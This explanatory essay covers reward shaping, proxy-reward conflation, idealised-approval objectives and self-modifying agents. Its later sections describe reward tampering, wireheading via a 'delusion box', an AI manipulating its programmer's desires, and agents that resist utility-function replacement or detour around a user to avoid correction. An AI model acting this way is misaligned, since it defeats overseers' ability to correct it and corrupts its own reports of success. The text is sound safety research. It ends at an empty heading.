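Designers often add rewards for progress because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly. This is called reward shaping, and it can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist who can move back and forth between four positions, loses 1 per move, and earns 100 for going on from the last position to the goal. The designer adds 3 for every move between positions in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes an account of a simulation from 1998 in which a bicycle that was rewarded for heading towards the goal, but not penalised for heading away, drove in circles around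 its starting point.

Klassen's slides present a remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

In the cyclist example, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. Moving forward still gives a reward of 2, but moving back now gives −4, so a step forward and back totals −2, as it did before the designer changed the reward.

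The method works because the added rewards cancel. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which after one step of discounting is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. If this continues forever with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so every policy's value shifts equally and their ranking doesn't change. Without discounting, the theorem needs extra conditions, including a final state that the agent is certain to reach.

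The potential can be anything, including the agent's own opinion. Suppose the agent in the two-room example is fond of room B, so that Φ(B) = 7 and the other potentials are 0. Going through door B adds an immediate reward of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, but each step inside the room then adds 0.9 × 7 − 7 = −0.7. The discounted sum of these later rewards is −7 on entering the room, or −6.3 from the start, so the agent's fondness for B cancels out. If room A gives an outside reward of 1 per step, A is still the agent's best choice. If there is no outside reward, the agent is indifferent between the rooms.

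Shaping can still affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials added to its estimates of how good each action is. So self-approval in this form acts as an initial guess that learning can correct, whereas under r = (1−γ)V the initial guess decides the outcome.

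Klassen adds that the ideal potential is the true value function, because the best achievable value then becomes 0 in every state. This resembles the empty result for r = V, except that the agent can still rank its actions. In the two-room example, if A gives a reward of 1 per step, the potentials are 9 for the start, 10 for A and 0 for B. Going to A then gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, while going to B gives −9, so the agent can tell which room is better without looking ahead. A designer checking for emptiness should therefore compare actions as well as the values of states.

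### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Potential-based shaping rewards an agent for changes in approval. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when the agent is rewarded for the level of approval instead. People often want something only because of what it leads to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike the taste but care about their health. Rewarding the vegetables as good in themselves confuses reward with value.

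Their definition of this mistake, which they call conflation, begins with the true reward r and the value function V\* of the best policy for r. There is no discounting in their setting, so V\* measures how much more the agent can expect to collect from a state than the long-run average. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, for some positive c, some k and some β above 0 and at most 1:

c r̂ + k = (1−β) r + β V\*

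The constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, without changing how it ranks policies. The number β is the degree of conflation.

Their example has three states: the common state, with reward 0; the instrumental goal, with reward −1; and the terminal goal, with a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step. It can then stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state. The best policy always moves and earns an average of ε(M−1)/(1+2ε) per step. The worst goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

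Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight conflation can make the worst policy the one that maximises the proxy. For any fixed positive level β₀, however small, there are values of M and ε for which every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 whenever the degree of conflation is above β₀. Their proof, in the extended version of the paper (2025), shows that ε below β₀/3 and M above 9/β₀² are enough.

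The next table is this reference's own illustration, with β = 0.1, ε = 0.03 and M = 1,000. Its values are relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value V\* | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 942 | 93 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 972 | 997 |

An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 93 per step in proxy reward but −1 in true reward. An agent that keeps moving earns only about 31 per step in proxy reward, because it spends 94% of its time in the common state, but it earns about 28 in true reward. The proxy is almost right about the terminal goal and puts 90% of its weight on the true reward, yet the policy that scores highest on it is the worst one available.

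A designer can cause conflation by rewarding milestones, but it can also arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a robot in a grid where only the treasure in the corner gives reward. People will prefer a path that approaches the treasure to one that leads away from it, even if neither path reaches it. A program built on the assumption that people judge only the reward collected so far will therefore assign reward to the squares near the treasure as well. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single moves by people who take the future into account in this way, such a program learns V\* itself, up to a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

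They also point to a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This fits their account, but it is one game, and they claim the theorem only for the three-state example. They expect a similar problem wherever the agent can rarely return to high-reward states but can easily stay in states with high value and low reward. They also think their exact definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

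The two-room result, where a mixture of outside reward and self-approval did no worse than lengthen the horizon, is compatible with all this because the two mixtures use different value functions. Marklund and colleagues compute V\* once from the true reward and then freeze it. In the two-room equation, the V inside the reward is the one the agent ends up with under the mixed reward.

For the two rooms this makes little difference. Freezing the ordinary values (10, 0 and 9) and mixing them in once at half weight makes the start worth 0.05 × 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.45, which is the first step towards the self-consistent answer. Mixing in the new values gives 9.4725, and repeating this leads to about 9.4737.

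In the three-state example, this difference changes what the agent does. The two approaches also scale V differently, so a fair comparison has to use the same scale for both. Suppose the discount is 0.99, the weight on (1−γ)V is 0.9, and ε and M are the same as before. With V frozen, staying at the instrumental goal is worth about 3,330 and moving on is worth about 2,930, so the agent stays. The frozen approval came from the prospect of reaching the terminal goal, but the agent keeps receiving it without going there.

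If V is self-consistent, the agent's approval must match what it will actually collect, so an agent that planned to stay at the instrumental goal would have to value it at −100, the discounted total of −1 per step. The agent moves on instead, as would any agent that cared only about the true reward and had an effective discount of 0.999. So if a reward includes someone's estimate of future prospects, the designer needs to know whether anything updates that estimate when the agent stops pursuing those prospects.

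Another option is to reward each action by its advantage, which is the value of taking it minus the value of the state the agent is in. This is potential-based shaping with V\* as the potential, averaged over where the action might lead, so the agent would get no extra reward for staying at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and colleagues, who note that the exact advantage preserves the best policies. But the agents that Knox and colleagues trained on learned approximations of it did poorly in a set of test environments.

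## Stating the conditions under which approval counts

An objective built on approval can have exactly one solution and still be wrong if the evaluator judges badly. A rater who scores summaries at the end of a long shift, without opening the articles, will give high marks to summaries that contain invented facts. The usual fix is to count only the approval an evaluator would give under good conditions, such as after reading the article and taking time to think.

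Philosophers call definitions of this kind response-dependent. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (Vallentyne, 1995) gives their rough general form: x has a property if and only if any being of sort B, presented with x under conditions C, would respond in manner R. For summaries, B might be adults who read the language fluently, C might be twenty minutes alone with the article, and R might be a score above 0.8. Because the definition uses "would", it also covers summaries that nobody reads.

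### Ideal observers and ideal conditions

Roderick Firth's 1952 paper *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* puts almost everything into B. An act is right, roughly, if an ideal observer would react to it favourably. The observer has six traits:

- omniscience about non-moral facts
- omnipercipience, the ability to imagine all of those facts vividly and at once
- disinterestedness, so that it makes no difference whose child is in danger
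- dispassionateness, meaning freedom from emotions such as jealousy that are directed at particular people
- consistency
- normality in every other respect

Firth limits the observer's omniscience to non-moral facts to avoid a circle, as the concept index of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, explains. An observer who knew all the moral facts would know which acts are right, so the definition would presuppose what it defines. The condition that the observer be "normal" is harder to defend. If "normal" means "like most people", anyone can check it with a survey, but the observer may share a common prejudice. If it means "as a person should be", the definition again relies on the kind of notion Firth was trying to define.

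Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value* (first published in 1989), relies on C instead. For him, a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing a thing to be desiring to desire it. His example is an addict who desires his high but wishes he didn't, and so doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal when a person has full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means imagining as completely as possible what having it would be like. As Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, "we" covers only the people who share the disposition, so in the extreme case a speaker may be speaking only for himself.

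Lewis's choice of attitude is useful for designing rewards. A reader may click on every lurid summary but wish she wanted them less. Her clicks record what she desires, but asking her which summaries she would like to enjoy comes closer to what she values.

A condition can avoid the word "good" and still build in a moral position. Firth's observer must be disinterested, which excludes special concern for its own friends and family. Nolan reports that Lewis thought a wholly universal ethics was "a betrayal of our particular affections". Someone who agrees with Lewis will regard Firth's observer as badly chosen, even though the condition of disinterestedness isn't circular.

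Lewis wrote his paper for the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). In the same symposium, Michael Smith holds that an action is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating in accordance with valid principles of reason. His example is a principle of limited altruism: if you can relieve someone's pain by some act, that act is to that extent desirable. A valid principle, for Smith, is one that lets us derive truths about what is desirable from truths about our circumstances. To check whether someone has deliberated in accordance with valid principles, we must therefore already know something about what is desirable.

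Johnston, who introduced the term "response-dependent", also appeals to reason. He holds that something is a value if and only if substantive reason supports valuing it. Substantive reason can provide grounds for criticising a person's ends as well as her choice of means.

Lewis had already objected to this kind of move, in a passage that Smith quotes and rejects. Lewis wrote that it wouldn't help to juggle terms by "classifying the disposition to value genuine values as a department of 'rationality'". Smith wanted to explain why people who judge an act right are normally moved to do it, and the circularity may be harmless for that purpose. He also concedes that if no such principles are valid, every judgement of rightness is strictly false. But a designer who needs to compute a score can't use Smith's condition until someone supplies the principles.

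### Wright's test for the conditions

Crispin Wright's test starts from a statement of the form "under conditions C, x is F if and only if the evaluator judges that x is F". Anyone can make such a statement true by defining C as whatever it takes for the evaluator to judge correctly. It then holds for good summaries, red tomatoes and the number of Jupiter's moons, and we learn nothing about any of them. Wright therefore requires C to be substantive, meaning that it must list particular conditions. He also requires that we can know the statement a priori, and that C doesn't presuppose facts about F that hold independently of anyone's opinion.

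We can state the conditions under which a judgement of colour counts without first settling which things are red. To judge whether a tomato is red, the evaluator must look at it in plain view and ordinary daylight, with working eyes and enough attention.

Shape is a harder case. To judge whether a field is square, an observer has to look at it from several positions or measure its sides in turn, and this works only if the field keeps its shape in the meantime. The list of conditions must therefore include that the field's shape stays the same, a fact that doesn't depend on the observer's judgement.

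In a 1988 paper on moral values, Wright argued that morality also fails the test. A person can carefully study an act's motives and consequences and still misjudge it. The conditions therefore have to require a morally suitable judge, and deciding who is suitable takes a moral judgement.

Similar problems arise in instructions for raters:

| Condition on the rater | Can a stranger check it without judging the summary? |
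|---|---|
| She has read the whole article | Yes |
| She doesn't know which model wrote the summary | Yes |
| She is unbiased | Only after someone spells it out, for instance as "her pay doesn't depend on the score" |
| She gives accuracy its proper weight | No, because "proper" presupposes a standard for summaries |

The last condition is of some use to an experienced editor, who can consult a standard she already has. But a programmer can't enforce it, and two editors may score the same summary differently while both believing they satisfy it.

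### Whether best opinion makes something good or detects it

Even if approval under the stated conditions always agrees with the facts about goodness, it remains open whether things are good because they are approved or approved because they are good. Plato's *Euthyphro* raises this question and also contains an early attempt to restrict which approval counts. Euthyphro first counts the love of any god, but the gods quarrel, so some acts would be both pious and impious. He then defines piety as what *all* the gods love. Socrates replies that a carried thing is a carried thing only because someone carries it. If the gods love pious acts because they are pious, then their love is not what makes those acts pious.

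Wright restates this as a question of whether best opinion, meaning judgement under the ideal conditions, determines the facts or tracks facts that hold anyway. The realist takes the second view. Wright's 1987 lecture text, *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, describes realism as a mixture of modesty, in holding that the truth doesn't depend on what people believe, and presumption, in supposing that we can discover a good deal of it. For Wright, passing his test is evidence that best opinion determines the facts, provided that nothing else explains the agreement better.

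Agreement between two things doesn't by itself show which one explains the other. Nolan illustrates a related point with a soldier whose captain orders her to plant a flag on a hill. We can describe her as maximising a quantity that is highest when the flag is on the hill. But she values the flag's being there because of the order, not the other way round.

How a designer should respond to a surprising score depends partly on whether it measures a fact about the text or readers' reactions to it. Whether a summary contains an invented fact depends on the article it summarizes, so a rater who misses one is wrong however good her working conditions were, and checking the summary against the article can show the mistake. Whether the summary is pleasant to read plausibly depends on how readers react under stated conditions. If so, no further evidence could show that all readers under those conditions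 were mistaken, and changing the conditions changes what "pleasant" means. Most scores mix the two kinds of judgment, which is a reason to collect them separately.

### Conditions proposed for machines

Some writers on artificial intelligence want to use idealised approval as the objective of a machine far more capable than its designers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with a person who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense he wants box B, and a helper who knew where the diamond was would give it to him. Yudkowsky extends this idea to humanity. The machine should predict what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It should act where the predicted wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. It should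 also extrapolate and interpret those wishes as we would wish.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classes this as a form of indirect normativity, in which the designers specify a process for finding the standard instead of writing the standard down. He argues that no ethical theory has the support of a majority of philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and designers who picked a theory to write in directly would probably choose badly. He also discusses an alternative in which the machine does whatever is morally right and uses its superior intelligence to work out what that is.

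Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip experiment, tried to define the idea mathematically in 2012. His definition identifies a particular person's brain from a large record of its inputs and outputs. It then places this person in a simulated environment with an effectively unlimited computer and as much time as he likes. The objective is the utility function he would eventually write down. Nobody has to run the simulation, since a capable machine could reason about its output, much as a mathematician can reason about a sum without adding every term.

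| Proposal | Substantive conditions | Where "better" comes back in |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Knowing more non-moral facts, thinking faster | Becoming the people we wished we were, growing up together in the right way, extrapolating as we would wish |
| Doing what is morally right | None | The whole objective |
| Christiano's definition | The person, the environment, the computer, the rule for stopping | Nowhere in the definition, but in every choice the simulated person makes about how to think |

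The objective of doing what is right fails Wright's test completely, but it could still guide a machine that had learned what people mean by "right". Bostrom suggests coherent extrapolated volition as a fallback in case "right" has no definite meaning.

Even the condition "if we knew more" must be applied carefully, because the machine has to separate a person's mistakes from her aims. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 result that a program inferring aims from behaviour can't rule out, even by preferring simpler explanations, that a person is acting to frustrate her own preferences. The man with the boxes seems easy to interpret because we assume that he wants the diamond.

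### Who decides that a change is an improvement

Suppose a training course would change a rater's taste from vivid summaries to dry ones. She expects the course to dull her judgement, but after taking it she believes it cured her of a weakness. If she decides afterwards whether the change was an improvement, any course that makes its graduates approve of it counts as one. Having her decide beforehand avoids this problem, but she may then refuse a change that she needs. An outsider could decide instead, but then the objective depends on the outsider's approval rather than hers.

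Yudkowsky mainly lets people's present wishes decide, since they are to become the people they *wished* to be. His clause about extrapolating as we would wish adds a circularity. One method of extrapolation might have people read novels for a century, and another might have them study statistics. If the novel readers would endorse the first method and the statisticians the second, both methods satisfy the clause. Unless people's present wishes already favour one method, the clause then returns whichever method we started with, just as "G if and only if G" returns any guess about G.

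Christiano has since suggested improving the evaluator gradually, with each version approving the next. Small steps are easier to predict, and each new version can help check the one after it. But if each rater accepts any successor whose standard is within 1 point of its own on some scale, the tenth successor may differ from the original rater by 10 points, and the original rater might have rejected it if it had been proposed first. Keeping every successor within 1 point of the original rater stops this drift but also rules out any larger improvement. As a related safeguard, Yudkowsky wants the machine to take account of distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

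A similar idea about well-being holds that what is good for you is what you would want with full information. Critics doubt that this idealised person has any authority over the real one. Murphy (1999) reports Connie Rosati's version of this objection and a different one from David Sobel, who argues that the limits idealising removes play a fundamental part in how we come to value anything. A fully informed version of me might find my friendships dull, and it isn't obvious that I should then drop them. Peter Railton replied in 1986 by asking what the idealised person would want the real one to want, given the real person's life. My fully informed self might well want me to keep my friends.

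Railton's reply seems right about advice, but someone still has to choose how to improve the evaluator. The easiest improvements to defend add information that the evaluator already considers relevant. For example, a rater who wants summaries to be accurate has her own reason to defer to a version of herself who has read the article, but not to one with different tastes.

### When the order of the arguments decides the verdict

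Ideal conditions might also fail to produce a single verdict. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes this as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. Even one person could reach different verdicts, because what she hears first may change how she responds to what she hears next.

Suppose a rater is deciding whether to approve of a summary that opens an article about hospital errors with one patient's story. Her leaning starts at 0, and a positive number means she leans towards approving. Argument S, that the story helps readers grasp the harm an error does, raises the number by 5. Argument T, that one case misleads readers about how common errors are, lowers it by 4. An argument that goes against her current leaning moves the number only half as much as it otherwise would.

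| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, then T | 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Approves |
| T, then S | −4 | −4 + 2.5 = −1.5 | Disapproves |

Both runs involve the same person and the same arguments. The verdicts still differ after a second hearing in the opposite order. The run that began with S ends at 6, and the other ends at −1.

One reply is that halving the force of unwelcome arguments is a bias, and good conditions would exclude it. If she gives every argument its full force, their effects add up and she ends at 1 in either order. This is a good reply for arguments that work like separate pieces of evidence.

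Other arguments change the standard by which a person judges the rest. Suppose raters hear both the patient's story and the more general claim that individual stories are never evidence. A rater who accepts the claim first will disregard the story, but one who hears the story first may conclude from it that single cases can teach what statistics leave out, and so reject the claim. Each applies the standard she holds at the time and can explain why the other went wrong. Someone would have to decide which standard is correct before calling either order biased.

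Sobel considers a way to remove order effects when a person compares different lives. She experiences each life, forgets it before the next, and finally recovers all the memories together. He doubts that any single point of view could appreciate all the lives fairly. The method seems even less promising for arguments, because a rater who has recovered her memories still has to decide which standard to apply to the other evidence.

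Yudkowsky's answer is to act only where the extrapolations agree. This avoids arbitrary verdicts, but it gives none on this summary and perhaps few on questions that divide people. Christiano's definition would give a verdict, because the simulated person would encounter the arguments in one particular order. That verdict would be informative, since it doesn't depend on what the machine prefers, but a small change to the simulation might reverse it.

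Lewis could narrow "we", so that different people have different values. But the two runs involve a single rater, so he would have to make value relative to a history of reflection as well as to a person. Smith would find that hard to accept. He argues that a citizen of Leningrad can't sensibly disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin, because only their upbringings explain the difference. Likewise, if only the order of the arguments explains why the two verdicts differ, the rater in one run can't say that the rater in the other made a mistake.

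The length of reflection matters too. Christiano later worried that someone who thinks for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced they are living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what a person would say after a few hours under ordinary conditions. A shorter reflection gives early arguments fewer chances to change how the person hears later ones, though in the example two arguments were enough for this to happen.

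Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change the target instead. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what it means to align a system with preferences that change or conflict across contexts. They propose standards that suit the system's social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. For a summary writer, editors, readers and patients could agree that a story may open a summary only if the next sentence gives the frequency of such errors. They might have agreed on a different rule if they had heard the arguments in another order. But once they have written this one down, a rater can apply it without reflecting on what she would approve of under ideal conditions.

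## Fixing which version of the evaluator counts

Conditions such as reading the whole article specify how an evaluator judges, but not whether her earlier or later standards count. Suppose a rater joins a project in March preferring sober summaries, but by June the model's livelier summaries have changed her preference. If the objective is her approval in June, it rewards the model for changing her. Scoring the June summaries by her March standard avoids this, because the change in her preference doesn't affect the score.

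"Do what I approve of" has two readings, depending on which version of the evaluator counts. The agent should act the same way under both as long as it can't affect the evaluator. Once it can, the right actions can differ sharply, especially if the evaluator is part of the agent.

### Asking a fixed question

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, imagines a programmer who tries to give an AI the principle "Do what I want" and ends up with these utilities:

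| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| The programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

If X is hard to obtain and Y is plentiful, such as iron atoms, the AI does best by making the programmer strongly want Y and then supplying it. Yudkowsky argues that the obvious repairs fail. If the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it still gains by making him want something it can supply with near certainty. Banning the AI from changing him would also stop it from talking to him, since conversation changes people. Banning particular methods would still leave the AI with a reason to find others.

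The problem arises because the AI can choose the row of the table as well as the column. One commenter on the essay suggested holding the programmer's desire fixed and letting the AI improve only the quantities. The programmer weakly wants X now, so the AI would compare only the 20 and the 0 in the top row, and it would gain nothing by changing what he wants.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first calculates 2 + 3. The second calculates what it will display in response, so whatever it displays is correct. It has the same defect as "G if and only if G". Yudkowsky thinks people resemble the first calculator. When we ask what we should do, we are asking a fixed question, roughly how to keep people from harm and how everyone can have more fun, rather than asking what we will end up deciding. But nobody can write the whole question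 down, so an AI would have to work it out by studying us.

Philosophers call an expression rigid if it picks out the same thing in every situation we use it to discuss. "The tallest person in the room" isn't rigid, because it picks out somebody else when someone taller walks in. "Whatever the rater prefers at the time" picks out a new standard when the rater's taste changes, but "the standard the rater had on 1 March" does not. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky resists the comparison with rigid expressions. In his view, someone who thinks of geometry on hearing the word "numbers" has attached the sound to a different subject. He cares about the standard itself, not about any power that words have to refer to it. This disagreement matters little to someone writing an objective, since the standard stays fixed either way.

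Choosing the date is harder. The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments where the fixed question comes from and whether it needs a date. If a person's preferences change, it is unclear whether she meant something different by "I should" before the change or was wrong at one of the two times. It is also unclear what to say if she has only learned more. In another comment, someone reprograms everyone to like murder, which seems a good reason to keep the earlier preferences. But a visitor from 1800 who kept to the preferences of that time might refuse to hear the arguments against slavery.

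Using the evaluator's standard from a fixed date therefore blocks improvement as well as manipulation, unless that standard already allows some changes. Yudkowsky thinks our standards do, because we can be open to moral arguments that alter our values. Similarly, a rater might decide in March that evidence about the article should change her scores but flattery shouldn't. A designer can also fix the date by having the rater score each action before the agent takes it.

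### Agents that rewrite their own utility functions

In their 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues examine how the choice between present and future evaluation affects an agent that can rewrite its own utility function. In their model, each action determines both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can keep its utility function unchanged by choosing the one it already has. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's power by allowing any rewrite at any step.

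Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function returns the latest reward. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces this function with "return 1", which returns the maximum utility whatever happens on the board.

Whether the agent types the command depends on how it values a future in which it has done so. Let *u* be its present utility function and π its present policy, and let *u′* and π′ be the ones it would have after the action. In simplified notation, the three ways of valuing an action are:

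- Hedonistic: the expected value of *u′* + γV(π)
- Ignorant: the expected value of *u* + γV(π)
- Realistic: the expected value of *u* + γV(π′)

The hedonistic agent scores each later step by the utility function it will have at that point. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step by *u*. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, while the realistic agent takes into account that a rewritten agent will behave differently.

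Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Rewriting the function takes one step, in which the agent earns nothing, and the new function returns 1 at every later step. The rewritten agent has no reason to play well, so suppose it earns nothing further under the original function.

| Value function | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting | What the agent does |
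|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | Plays on |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Plays on |

With these assumptions, the hedonistic agent rewrites itself whenever honest play earns less than γ per step, so only an agent that already does very well would decline. The ignorant agent declines only because rewriting would use up a step. If it could type the command and make a good move in the same step, as the 2016 model allows, it would value rewriting and not rewriting equally, at 6, and might rewrite itself by accident. It would then earn 0.6 by its original function instead of the 6 it predicted.

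By Theorem 14 in the paper, always installing the function that returns 1 is an optimal policy for hedonistic agents, because it earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step. (With γ = 0.9 the total is 10 instead of 9, because in the model the new function also scores the step that installs it.) The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave after the change.

Under Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove this one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a new policy that would do worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so installing this policy would lower the expected value of its present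 action, and an optimal agent therefore doesn't install it.

The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. That is an advantage over penalising all self-modification, which would also rule out useful changes. The agent may also adopt a policy that would act badly in situations it never reaches.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, so they call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well. The theorem is more useful for showing that, to preserve its goals, an agent must anticipate how a rewrite will change its behaviour and judge the result by its current objective. The theorem assumes that the agent already knows which of its actions are rewrites, and it does not show that the original objective was a good one.

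### When the present objective is wrong

A realistic agent protects a mistaken objective as carefully as a correct one. If its designers try to replace its utility function, it will resist, because the replacement would make the future worse as judged by its current function. For the same reason, an agent whose utility function is meant to change as it learns would prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning.

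The 2021 version of the paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues shows this in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. Its reward at each step is:

(weight on diamonds × diamonds in the area) + (weight on rocks × rocks in the area)

The designers want weights of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts by rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects both weights. Two other squares flip the weights when the agent steps on them. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that maximises the rewards it will receive does best by setting both weights to +1 and collecting everything.

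To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues use an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite themselves. When the agent plans at time *k*, it scores every simulated future state with the reward function it has at time *k*, even if a different function would be in place by then. They call this current-reward-function optimisation. It is a form of current-utility evaluation, in which an agent judges every future by its present objective, including futures where someone has altered the agent.

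The agent's plans may still change when its reward function does. It might spend an hour pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning around this:

- One variant takes the change into account. It predicts that after a correction it will act on the corrected function, which makes it a realistic agent. In the grid, it leaves the weights alone but walks around the user to avoid the correction.
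- The other variant ignores the change. It plans as if its present reward function would choose all its later actions. It neither touches the weights nor avoids the user.

Suppose that the present, mistaken function gives 0.6 per step for gathering rocks and −0.6 for gathering diamonds. The short route to the rocks passes the user, and the detour adds one step without reward. With γ = 0.9, both variants value the detour at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The variant that takes the change into account predicts that it will gather diamonds after the correction, so it values the short route at −6 and takes the detour. The other variant predicts that it will go on gathering rocks, so it values the short route at 6 and walks past the user, who corrects it.

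So an agent can pursue its present objective and still accept correction, but only if it plans using a false prediction about its own behaviour. Such an agent doesn't protect its reward function from accidents or from other people's changes. It also doesn't prepare for a new objective, and may leave itself unable to achieve it, for instance by pushing the diamonds where it can't retrieve them. It doesn't seek out the user either. If the route around the user had been shorter, the agent would have taken it and kept the wrong objective.

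The 2016 paper treats much the same blindness as a defect because an ignorant agent may damage itself. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether protecting the objective from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. I would usually prefer the correctable variant because designers seldom get an objective right the first time, but it needs some other protection against accidental changes.

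The learning algorithm may also determine which version of the evaluator counts, even if nobody intends it to. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will next take the action it currently rates highest, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next. Everitt and colleagues report analyses suggesting that some forms of SARSA may naturally account for changes to their future behaviour, and that Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

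Both variants also assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### A fixed standard and false evidence

Theorem 16 doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the program that sends it rewards. The agent's utility function returns the latest reward, so a future full of fake rewards scores highly by that same function.

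Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this possibility with an imaginary device they call a delusion box. The box sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent can supply a program that the box runs on the incoming observation. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. They consider four kinds of agent:

| What the agent maximises | What it does with the box |
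|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Reaching a goal, as shown by its observations | Fakes the observations that show success |
| Correct predictions of its observations | Replaces them with a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | Avoids using the box consistently, because faked observations teach it little |

The reward maximiser doesn't have to be sure that the box exists to use it. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so, at the latest, once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the reward it expects without the box. If that reward is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. This agent replaces only its reward and keeps receiving accurate information about everything else, whereas the goal-seeker and the predictor cut themselves off from it.

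Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative to the original agent is a simpleton that always receives a reward of 0, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. It receives a reward of 1 at every step while its original code is running, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping that code running longer.

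In the chess example, the agent's present utility function assigns 10 to using a box that supplies a reward of 1, and 6 to honest play. Current-utility evaluation doesn't prevent the agent from choosing the box, because the box changes the evidence without changing the standard. A rater has the same weakness if the model can choose which version of the article she reads. Even if her March standard is excellent, she would approve of an invented fact that appears in a doctored copy.

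Bill Hibbard's answer in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* is to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from its observations. An agent that models the delusion box correctly would then give no credit for the fake successes the box displays. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad one will have simpler problems first, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

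Everitt and colleagues test the idea on another version of their grid, in which the agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward based on the camera image encourages it to cover the lens with these pictures and visit the goal area. A reward based on the agent's beliefs can avoid this if the agent has learned to predict what it will see after removing the pictures, because that requires keeping track of the real diamonds. The reward program must read those beliefs correctly, which may be difficult if they are stored in a neural network. The agent's predictive model can also change, so the designer again has to choose between an agent that protects the model and one that ignores the change.

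### Whether trained agents aim at reward

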